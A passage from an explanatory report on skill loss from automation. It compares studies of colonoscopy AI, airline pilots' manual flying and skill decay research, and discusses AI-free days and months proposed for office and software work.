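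AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, without AI, the rates of both the less experienced and the experienced doctors were not significantly different from their starting rates. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors showed neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

The less experienced group appears to have kept more than half of its gain, but most of this comes from a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies. In the last phase, three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25. The other four, who had been finding more polyps from the start, did 88% of the group's procedures. Their combined detection rate, calculated from the published figures, was 37.5% before AI and 38.8% after it. The paper's statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, also showed almost no change.

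These doctors were also still learning. Their last-phase procedures came on average about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and they might have improved in that time if they had never used AI, so a flat result could hide some never-skilling. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped changing after their first 300 colonoscopies.

### How large a loss the Norwegian study could have missed

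For the experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.93 between the first and last phases, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event at two times, and the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no change.

The range is easier to judge as percentages. The experienced doctors started at 28.3%, and the lower end of the range works out as follows:

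starting odds = 0.283 ÷ 0.717 = 0.395

odds at the lower end = 0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300

detection rate at the lower end = 0.300 ÷ 1.300 = 23%

The same steps with 1.12 give 31%, so the experienced doctors' true rate after AI could have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%. The study does not rule out a fall from 28% to 23%, which would be a serious loss, nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the less experienced doctors, the range is about 27% to 39%.

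The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 (range 0.53 to 0.89), which corresponds to a loss of 2 to 11 percentage points. A true loss of two to five points would fit both studies. By a rough calculation, if AI had affected both groups of experienced doctors equally, the two estimates would differ by at least this much by chance about 7% of the time. The disagreement between Poland and Norway is therefore weaker than the headlines "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest.

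The measure is noisy for individual doctors. Among the experienced Norwegians, three found fewer polyps after using AI than before, and three found more. One doctor's detection rate fell from 36% to 28%, and another's rose from 14% to 28%, though the second doctor did only 47 procedures in the last phase.

### Does the loss fade after AI is removed?

Pedersen and colleagues explain the contrast by timing. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, those in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. If AI weakens unaided detection only during periods when doctors also work with it, the effect would appear in Poland but not in Norway.

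The Polish schedule effectively gave doctors intermittent breaks from AI, with whole days of unaided work among the AI days, but detection on the unaided days still fell below its earlier level. If AI caused the decline, regular days off did not prevent it. They may have reduced it, but there is no way to know because no group of Polish doctors used AI every day.

The Norwegian schedule resembles a long break. On average, the experienced doctors' procedures in the last phase, without AI, came about four months after those in the AI phase, and each doctor did about 174 of them. With that much unaided practice, their performance could have dipped at first and then recovered. The published results pool the whole phase, so they would not show such a dip. Comparing each doctor's first 30 procedures after removal with the later ones would directly test whether the effect fades, although with so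 few doctors it could detect only a large dip.

Other differences between the studies could also explain the contrast.

The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimeters, while the Polish one includes adenomas of any size. AI mostly helps doctors find very small adenomas, so a doctor who has come to rely on it might lose the habit of looking for those and still notice larger ones. The loss would then appear only in the Polish figures. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland did not change, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors did get worse at finding small adenomas, but this may have mattered less to patients than the headline figure suggests.

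Losing AI may also have had little effect on the experienced Norwegian doctors because they had not relied on it. AI did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it or made little use of it. Some doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing. A doctor who ignores the AI's boxes keeps searching for herself, so removing them should not make her worse at it. In Poland, too, detection on AI days was no higher than before AI, but the researchers did not record how much attention the doctors paid to the AI.

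Experience is a less likely explanation. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial discussed below, describes the Polish drop as especially marked among less experienced doctors, but all 19 Polish doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They are best compared with the six experienced Norwegians, since both groups were well past their training. The studies also differed in their patients, since only the Norwegian one included people with inflammatory bowel disease, and in their AI systems, which came from different manufacturers. Norway had no sudden change in its patients comparable to the one in Poland when screening was suspended.

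The idea that the effect fades is therefore plausible but untested. The researchers did not follow the Polish doctors after they stopped using AI, and did not measure the Norwegian doctors' unaided work while they were still using it.

### Three years at a hospital in Yokohama

A Japanese study complicates the timing explanation, because its doctors also moved between AI and unaided work and did not get worse. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients evenly between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics and analyzed 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

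The researchers classed doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived as high detectors, and the rest as low detectors. They then tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves up or down with each result, so that a lasting change appears as a bend in the line. Both groups improved when they worked with AI. Without it, high detectors also improved, while low detectors neither improved nor declined.

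In Poland, by contrast, detection rates fell most at the centers where they had started highest. If working on and off with AI were enough to harm unaided detection in skilled doctors, it should have done so in Yokohama too. Detection may dip early and then improve over three years, or the Polish drop may have had little to do with AI.

The Japanese result is still weak evidence that AI does no harm. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, in *Endoscopy*, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill doctors. But every doctor had access to AI, so nobody knows how much those with high detection rates would have improved in three years of ordinary practice without it. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection. The study also excluded procedures by novices, took place at a single hospital, and included developers of the AI system among its researchers,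 as the editorial acknowledges.

A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in these data doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones, which would be a drawback of using the tool and not a loss of skill. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to rooms, and an invasive cancer is much harder to overlook than a tiny polyp. More patients with cancer may instead have ended up in the rooms without AI, for reasons that matching did not capture.

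### What a day without AI would cost patients

A doctor who practices without AI does so on real patients, unlike an analyst who drafts a report alone. If the pooled trial results are right, doctors find adenomas in about eight fewer patients out of every 100 when AI is switched off. A doctor who does ten colonoscopies on an AI-free day would then miss an adenoma she would have found with AI in about one patient.

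Experienced doctors may lose much less by working without AI. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which AI did not significantly raise experienced doctors' adenoma detection rate, though it helped them find more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can lead to cancer. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 trial at centers that already found many adenomas, also showed no significant gain in the rate, and the extra adenomas found with AI were mostly very small. Zhou's own hospital tried AI for three months, found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and did not continue with the system.

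Junior doctors gain more from AI. In the 2026 trial, they were among those who clearly benefited, and the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in almost eight more patients per 100 with AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, also found a gain. It identifies how training with AI affects later unaided performance as the priority question for future research.

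Patients therefore lose least from AI-free sessions when their doctors have already learned the skill. Trainees probably need unaided practice more, but their patients would lose more from it. Practice on simulators or recorded videos would avoid this harm, if the skill transfers to real procedures.

### Proposals for practice without AI

Doctors have proposed AI-free practice in letters responding to the Polish study. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separately track doctors' results with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) propose periodic AI-off sessions for trainees, along with competence tests and special teaching on serrated lesions. Neither letter specifies how long or how frequent the sessions should be.

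Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes. Structured AI-free training sessions had the support of 84%, and 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI, which have a precedent in aviation. The survey measured opinions, not performance. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, and AI was still rare in most of the participants' workplaces.

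Official guidance does not recommend breaks. In December 2025, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. The lead author, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies and told Lenharo that no established solution to deskilling exists. The society's panel agreed on six statements, including that doctors should have basic competence in standard procedures before using AI and should learn not to rely on it exclusively. Another, with 92% agreement, is that hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

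The explanatory text adds that hospitals might withdraw an AI system if it has unwanted effects. It also suggests that doctors who have used AI might need a washout period without it to allow a fair assessment of how it has affected their abilities. The purpose of this break would be to measure AI's effect, and it might not restore any lost skills. The panel found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence in the usual way, so the statements rest on expert opinion. It made no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn without it first.

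Some specialists oppose AI-free training. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, compare AI to scope guides, devices that show the position of the tube inside the body. Trainees learn to combine the guide with what they see and feel, and can adapt when they don't have it. Lei and colleagues would rather teach trainees to work with AI, for example through simulated cases where the software and the doctor disagree.

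Nobody appears to have tested any of these proposals. The Polish and Japanese doctors alternated between AI and unaided work, but neither study compared them with doctors who used AI all the time. The Norwegian doctors lost AI support and did not get it back during the study, so it cannot show whether any benefit of a break would last once they resumed using AI. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the loss of unaided skill itself as a signal from a single before-and-after study, which still needs confirmation.

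Monitoring is the easiest proposal to adopt, since many hospitals already collect the figures, but it would work poorly for individual doctors. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided colonoscopies could have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 37%. Reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take roughly 820 unaided procedures before AI and another 820 after it. At 200 unaided procedures a year, a doctor would need about four years to complete the second set. A hospital could detect a decline sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but it would not learn which doctors needed practice.

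## Airline pilots and practice without automation

Airlines have made pilots practice without automation for decades, whereas specialists have only proposed regular AI-off sessions for doctors. Pilots train and take tests in simulators with the autopilot off, and regulators encourage them to fly parts of ordinary flights by hand. Cockpit automation is mostly conventional software, not AI, but it also leaves people with skills they rarely use and may suddenly need.

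### What the automation took over

Pilots used to scan their instruments constantly, decide which control movements would keep the aircraft at the right heading, altitude and speed, and make those movements. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the flight controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates the control movements needed and displays them as cues. The crew enter the route into a flight management computer before departure, and the computer tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from each point to the next. Another system monitors for faults and displays recommended responses.

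Pilots can switch off some of these systems and keep others on. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director's cues moves the controls by hand, while the automation still does most of the calculation. Flying on "raw data" means turning off the flight director as well and working from the basic instruments.

Airlines need pilots who can fly manually because the automation can disconnect when conditions are worst. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. All 228 people aboard died. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, list the crash among the accidents that exposed poor manual flying skills, which they attribute to a lack of recent practice and training.

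### Hand skills last better than thinking skills

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from an experiment published in 1971. Researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their skill at scanning instruments and handling the controls, but became significantly worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

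Casner and colleagues studied whether years of automated flying have a similar effect. They tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different systems switched on and off.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During descent, they were more than 10 knots off an assigned speed 8% of the time with full automation and 15% on raw data. They were more than 300 feet off an assigned altitude 2% of the time with full automation and 10% on raw data. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest decline.

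When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed their assigned speeds more often with more automation. They missed 38% of them when flying by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only 6% on raw data. Misunderstanding a half-automated cockpit can be fatal. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the crash of a China Airlines A300. The first officer was flying by hand and accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, which increased the thrust. The crew reduced the thrust but then engaged the autopilot and did not notice that it was trimming the aircraft nose-up. Pilots can learn to avoid such mistakes only by practicing with the automation on.

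The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. For these tasks, Casner and colleagues had them navigate without the flight management computer, then secretly disabled the fault warnings and made instruments fail.

| Error | Pilots who made it |
|---|---|
| Misplaced the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Did not set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
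| Descended below the permitted minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter away from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 |
| Followed a faulty heading indicator off course | 6 of 16 |
| Followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot navigated without a serious error. The others still knew how to work the older navigation equipment, since all but one tuned it correctly. They made errors because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next. When instruments were faulty, nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the bad altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit.

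These results are weaker evidence of lost skill than they look. Nobody had tested the pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used the automation. It therefore measured what Trattner calls tool-removal cost, which can be large even if no skill has faded. Some skill had probably faded, though, because all 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in the older navigation methods and none still practiced them.

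About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). With so few pilots, the first correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had fallen out of the habit of following along while the computer navigated, and so had lost the skill. But some pilots may be less attentive in general, which would make them both daydream and make mistakes regardless of any effect of automation.

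If the first explanation is right, pilots could preserve the skill without switching off the automation. Airlines already expect crews to check each new descent point from the computer with a rough calculation of their own, and to check each new course against a chart. An analyst could estimate a figure before reading the one her AI assistant produced. Casner and colleagues doubt that this fully solves the problem, because people find it hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

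### Recent practice and precise flying

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared pilots who fly often with pilots who do not. A European airline chose 126 of its pilots at random, so the sample did not consist of volunteers confident in their flying. Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. Eight minutes before touchdown, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to continue by hand using raw instrument data.

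The short-haul pilots had averaged 16 or 17 landings in the previous 30 days, and the long-haul pilots only two to four. The long-haul pilots followed the ideal path less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school did. Long-haul captains had nearly 15,000 hours, more than four times as many as short-haul first officers, but this did not make up for how seldom they landed.

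An earlier report by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, covered 57 pilots, many of whom are probably in the larger sample. Of the 27 long-haul captains, 7 strayed outside the limits for a pilot's license test, compared with 2 of the 30 short-haul first officers. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence for a difference in precision is much stronger, since the captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice the first officers'.

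Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. In the 57-pilot study, the captains were about 20 years older than the first officers. The captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practiced manual flying. The first officers' advantage may therefore have come partly from their training sessions rather than from daily flying.

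This may not contradict Casner and colleagues' finding that hand skills last, because the studies used different thresholds. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the instrument's needle reached the end of its scale, while the license limit in the Airbus studies was a deflection of one dot, well short of that. A pilot could fly noticeably less precisely than she used to and still avoid every error that Casner and colleagues counted.

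### What the rules require and what they only encourage

In a 2013 alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble, though it acknowledged that automation had made flying safer. In a 2017 alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, the FAA announced that it had added six kinds of manual flying to the training that airlines must provide. The table separates the US requirements from the advice.

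| Practice | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days, which can be in a simulator | Required |
| Regular proficiency checks and simulator training | Required |
| Manual training in slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, instrument departures and arrivals, recovery from upsets, stalls and bounced landings | Required |
| Hand-flying whole departures and arrivals on ordinary flights, at least periodically | Encouraged |
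| A minimum number of hours of hand-flying | None, and the FAA advises against one without scientific evidence |

The landing requirement does not specify how much of a flight the pilot must fly by hand. Long-haul pilots in the Airbus study averaged 7 to 10 landings per 90 days, at least twice the American minimum. If lack of practice did make them less precise, a pilot could comfortably meet the minimum and still get worse.

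On ordinary flights, the FAA lets the captain decide whether to fly by hand, and the captain should weigh the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. This is sensible with passengers aboard, but it means pilots mostly practice when flying is easy and have to meet the hard cases in a simulator. The FAA also notes that crews have to use the autopilot at many cruising altitudes because aircraft fly so close above one another, and that several pilots share one landing on long flights with extra crew. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's fuller guidance on the subject, likewise recommends practices to airlines.

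There is little evidence on how often pilots take up the encouragement. In Casner and colleagues' study, which predates the 2017 alert, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only 2 turned off the flight director too. Opinions on skill loss are easier to find. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports a survey of 5,650 people whose overall view was that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. In October 2026, a former Boeing instructor expressed the same view in The New Indian Express article *'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills'*.

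The FAA notes that a 2013 bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also observed that continuous use of automation does not maintain manual skills. In July 2026, EASA overhauled its simulator rules to set standards by what a device can do and to support virtual and mixed reality, according to Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'*. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward specific requirements for cockpit AI systems. More capable cockpit AI could take over more of the thinking tasks that pilots in Casner and colleagues' study found hardest.

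### How skills fade and come back

The FAA wants scientific evidence before any airline sets a quota for hand-flying, and research on skill decay is the obvious place to look for it. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarizes the best-known pooled analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998). That analysis found that people lost almost no skill in the first day after training, but after more than a year without practice they had lost 1.40 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. However, only 2% of the data points covered more than a year, and half covered a week or less.

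In the 1998 analysis, people also lost more skill on thinking tasks (1.15 SD) than on physical ones (0.75 SD), the same pattern as in the 1971 pilot study. They lost much more accuracy than speed, which makes it harder for people to judge their own skill, because they may still work fast while making more mistakes.

Learning a skill thoroughly at first should also slow its loss. People who keep practicing a task they can already do may come to do it with little conscious effort, and Tatel cites an analysis in which this extra practice improved retention by 0.63 SD. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of such an effect, but most of the studies they reviewed did not report enough to measure it. The 1971 pilot study advised regulators that hand skills need only occasional practice once pilots have learned them thoroughly, while thinking skills need more frequent practice however well people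 learned them. Casner and colleagues found hand skills largely intact but still think pilots could benefit from some additional practice on raw data.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which pooled 457 reports, found that people's accuracy in skills that involve movement fell by a further 0.08 SD for each month without regular use. They lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13.

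People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In one of the early studies that Tatel describes, a psychologist taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Others who tried similar experiments also relearned faster. Psychologists' two main explanations of forgetting are that the memory of a movement weakens and that other things people have learned interfere with recalling it. In both cases, part of the skill survives, so practice can build on it.

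People can relearn a skill so quickly during a test that their average score hides how much they had lost. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who returns after a long gap, misses her first putt by two feet, and then puts each of the next nine within six inches of the hole. A pilot whose instruments fail in flight has no chance to warm up, so the first attempt matters most.

### A worked example of spacing practice

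The monthly rate allows a rough calculation of how to spread practice over a year:

loss just before the next practice = 0.08 × months since the last one

Suppose a pilot has time for ten practice sessions a year, does no other manual flying, and regains her full skill in each session. If she does all ten in one two-week block, she will have lost 0.92 SD by the next block 11.5 months later, which would take an average pilot to about the 18th percentile. If she splits them into two blocks six months apart, her greatest loss is about 0.46 SD (the 32nd percentile). If she spaces them evenly, about one every five weeks, she never loses more than about 0.10 SD (the 46th percentile).

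A single session may not restore all the skill the pilot has lost. If each session restored only half, her loss before each one would settle at about 0.19 SD, still a fifth of the loss with one annual block. By the same arithmetic, an analyst who wants to keep her writing skills would do better with an AI-free day every five weeks than with two weeks without AI each summer. The rate of loss used here comes from skills that involve movement. Skills that depend on thinking probably fade faster, which would make short gaps more important.

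The calculation is only a rough guide. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by about 0.08 SD a month when people had no known chance to practice and by only about 0.02 SD a month when they had occasional chances. But the studies with occasional practice began with much larger losses, so their total loss was smaller only after about ten months. The studies also covered different tasks and people, which may explain some of these differences.

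The rate also does not explain the Airbus results. A long-haul pilot with 2.4 landings a month should lose only 0.03 SD in the roughly 12 days between landings. The gap in precision between the fleets was many times larger. Either pilots need more practice than a landing every 12 days provides, or much of the difference came from the aircraft and the pilots' training. Randomly assigning pilots to fly more by hand could settle this, but none of these studies did so.

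### What pilots have that people on an AI break do not

Airlines train pilots in specific skills, such as recovering from a stall or flying when the airspeed readings are false, rather than telling them to use less automation for a week. Participants in the two-week AI trial were told which websites to avoid, but they decided for themselves whether to write, code or reason during that time. An analyst could practice a specific skill by, for example, building a forecast from raw figures or finding the error in a colleague's model.

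Pilots also take a test with a pass mark. A needle more than one dot off center is outside the limit for every pilot. Without such a test, people have to judge their own skill, and they can be badly wrong. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which pilots rated their manual skills more highly than their simulator performance justified, and flew below the standard for certification. Office work has few such agreed standards, although a firm could have two people mark an unaided draft without knowing who wrote it.

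A third feature is the fixed schedule. The pilots at the European airline had four simulator sessions a year whether or not they felt rusty. People who take a break from AI tend to choose a convenient time, as one student in the South Korean diary study did.

Airlines also pay for pilots' practice. The airline in the simulator study scheduled the sessions as work, and recurrent training is part of the job. Because the law requires every airline to train and check its pilots, no airline can undercut its rivals by skipping this. A freelance programmer who practices without AI loses income because she works more slowly, and her competitors may not be practicing. An employer that declares an AI-free day pays for the time, but nobody has to choose a skill to practice or test it.

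Pilots' practice seems to work less well when it has no fixed schedule or pass mark. Hand-flying on ordinary flights has neither, and only 2 of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study ever practiced on raw data. Training can also fail to teach the intended skill. The pilots who had practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed, possibly because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures.

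Few people who use AI need a system this strict. An analyst who loses access to her AI assistant can usually take another day to finish a report, and she will probably relearn a skill faster than she first learned it. Relearning it when she needs to may take less effort than practicing all year. But waiting to relearn is a poor plan for anyone who has to perform on the first attempt or who relies on the skill to notice the AI's mistakes.

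## AI-free days and months at work

Airlines give pilots manual practice because regulators require it. Programmers and office workers who fear losing skills to AI have no such requirement, but in 2026 some began proposing their own rules, from a weekly day without AI to a whole month. A few people deleted their accounts.

### A weekly day without coding assistants

The website No AI Fridays urges software teams to switch off their AI coding assistants one day a week and spend it writing code by hand, reading the documentation and thinking problems through. The other rules are half joking. A team may go without AI for up to seven days a week, but anyone who wants less than one day is "pushing it, mate". The organizer, who posts online as lazilyevaluated, compares a quick look at an assistant to a drink for someone trying to quit drinking.

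AI-free days have serious benefits besides preserving skill. Developers who hand decisions to an assistant stop noticing the trade-offs, and a day without it lets them review those decisions. Teams also save tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and may write an ordinary script for a chore they had been giving to the assistant. The organizer adds that coding by hand is more fun.

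AI tools that review code may stay on, because a developer can learn from their comments on code she wrote herself. This exception is sensible, since people who practice without correction may repeat their mistakes. But a developer whose AI reviewer finds her errors gets less practice at finding them, and that was the skill on which AI users fell furthest behind in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

It is unclear whether any company follows the rule. At the end of August 2026, the site listed one participant, htmx, a free library for building web pages. The organizer claimed to have mandated the day there as chief executive, but that title is a running joke. According to htmx's lore page, its creator once declared everyone CEO and will confirm the title to anybody who asks, so the mandate may bind no one.

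### A month without AI

No Sloptober (2026) challenged people to give up all tools based on language models for October 2026. The name comes from "slop", slang for careless AI output. The organizer calls it a fast for the mind and a personal challenge, not a judgment of others. The strict version rules out chatbots, coding agents, AI summaries in search results and AI code review, at home and at work. Participants may make exceptions for translation tools and for employers who insist on AI.

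The organizer also suggests activities for the month, such as learning a new programming language, cleaning up AI-written code, building a game, or repeating short coding exercises. This makes it more like a training plan than a ban alone would be, but participants choose their own tasks and nobody assesses the results. Participants are invited to write about their experience, good or bad, though those who quit early may be less inclined to do so.

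Personal accounts suggest that a break from AI can involve little practice of one's own skills. In *One week after deleting my LLM accounts*, Mark Carrigan describes giving up ChatGPT and Claude in July 2026 to find out where they helped him and where he used them out of habit. He mostly let idle questions drop, including one about the economics of escape rooms that would once have led to a half-hour chat. He left a faulty warning light on his air filter unfixed and abandoned a plan to reorganize his blog. He did the thinking himself only once, when a health question came up and he realized he already knew the answer. He was off work that week, so the account covers few of his professional skills. He expected to return to chatbots eventually, but not before August.

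*One month without AI* (Bustikiller, 2026), a developer's post, describes the work habits that led to a longer break. The developer had not written a line of code at work for several months and was running several AI agents at once. Some tasks that would have taken 20 minutes by hand took an agent five minutes, but the developer then took two days to review them because so many others were waiting. The turning point came when a coworker noticed that a test in the developer's code did not test the change it was meant to cover. The developer looked again and agreed, which suggests that they had probably stopped checking, a form of overreliance, but may not have lost the ability to check.

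### Employers: brain exercises, AI-free days and token budgets

Many employer schemes to prevent skill loss don't involve breaks from AI. Lubnina (2026), in *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*, a Russian radio report from October, reports that Dropbox, the file-storage company, was studying ways to protect staff from "cognitive atrophy" caused by AI. The options, which Lubnina takes from the magazine Fast Company, include memory exercises, attention training and puzzles. Dropbox managers had also been on "analog" retreats with breathing exercises and no phones or laptops, which took them away from their work as well as from AI.

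Two property companies cited in the same report tried similar measures. Jones Lang LaSalle opened a room in Singapore in 2025 with lights and panels for visual training, and staff reportedly concentrated better. Fischer ran a three-month pilot with the University of Texas at Dallas in 2024 and reported gains in engagement, focus, creativity and well-being. ServiceNow, a business software company, offers "mind gyms", short exercises in focus and critical thinking. Fortune's *The tech attention crisis has hit the workplace* (2026) describes them as running on the company's AI-powered learning platform. ServiceNow's chief learning officer, Jayney Howson, also argues that employees need space to think without AI, according to Human Resources Director's *ServiceNow’s ‘mind gym’ gives employees a workout in critical thinking* (2026).

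Exercises like these might improve attention, but ten minutes of puzzles a day give a lawyer no practice at drafting contracts.

Partners at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) come closer to proposing a real break. They recommend AI-free days, which they compare to school tests without a calculator, although nobody grades an ordinary day at the office. The proposal also fits BCG's own diagnosis poorly. According to Lubnina, nearly 90% of managers in an internal survey blamed declining skills on blind trust in AI's answers, and more than half worried about the development of younger staff. A day without AI gives younger staff practice, but it doesn't train anyone to question AI's answers. Lubnina also mentions a rule from the entrepreneur Ryan Deiss, under which people do the first 10% of the thinking, AI does the next 80%, and people evaluate the result in the last 10%. This addresses blind trust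 more directly, but companies would still need a way to check that employees follow the rule.

Some firms want staff to use less AI because it is expensive. In October, Kobie's *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated* (2026) reported that Amazon had told its software engineers that not every task needs AI, as their token use surged. In July, The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) described employers changing their incentives as they realised how much AI was costing them. Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026) linked new controls to worries about "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible.

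Limits on AI spending could preserve skills by accident, but they target the wrong uses. An agent that spends hours on the tedious work of converting old files is expensive, but it may replace no skill that anyone wants to keep. These limits are less likely to affect a trainee who asks AI for the answer to every small problem, because her use costs very little, even though she may not be learning to solve the problems herself.

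### An AI-free day with about 120 people

The only measured result from an AI-free workday to have surfaced by early December 2026 comes from Atlassian, which makes software for teams. *AI Play/Pause Days*, its guide for managers, describes a trial in which about 120 people used AI for as much of their work as they could on one day and worked without it on another. On the day without AI, over 80% felt the urge to ask it something, and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use AI.

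These results are self-reported, and the trial did not test skill. People who have just spent two days thinking about AI are likely to feel surer about it, whether or not their judgment has improved. Atlassian, which makes its own AI assistant, also found that participants felt less stressed and could work on their priorities more easily on the day with AI. But nearly half of the comments from that day mentioned the effort of checking and correcting AI output.

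One day without AI is far too short to maintain a skill, but it may be an easy way to find out which tasks people hand to AI out of habit. A team could then choose some of those tasks to practice.

### What one day in five gives and costs

The output lost on an AI-free day depends on how much faster people work with AI, and surveys are an unreliable measure of that. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year.

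Suppose a developer does save ten hours. In a 40-hour week she gets through work that would take 50 hours by hand, so she works 1.25 times as fast with AI. If she spends one day in five without it, and AI speeds up all her work equally, then:

share of output lost = 1/5 × (1 − 1 ÷ speed with AI)

At a speed of 1.25, the loss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The table gives the loss at higher speeds and compares it with the loss from an AI-free October, which had 22 of the roughly 250 working days in 2026.

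| Speed with AI | AI-free Fridays: yearly output lost | AI-free October: yearly output lost | AI-free October: output lost that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 4% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 2 times | 10% | 4.4% | 50% |
| 5 times | 16% | 7% | 80% |

A weekly AI-free day can't reduce a team's output by more than a fifth, however fast AI becomes, and the team keeps four-fifths of what it gained from AI. This supports the No AI Fridays argument that a team with big productivity gains can spare one day of them. But the loss grows as the tools improve, so a team that loses 4% this year might lose 10% once its assistants are faster.

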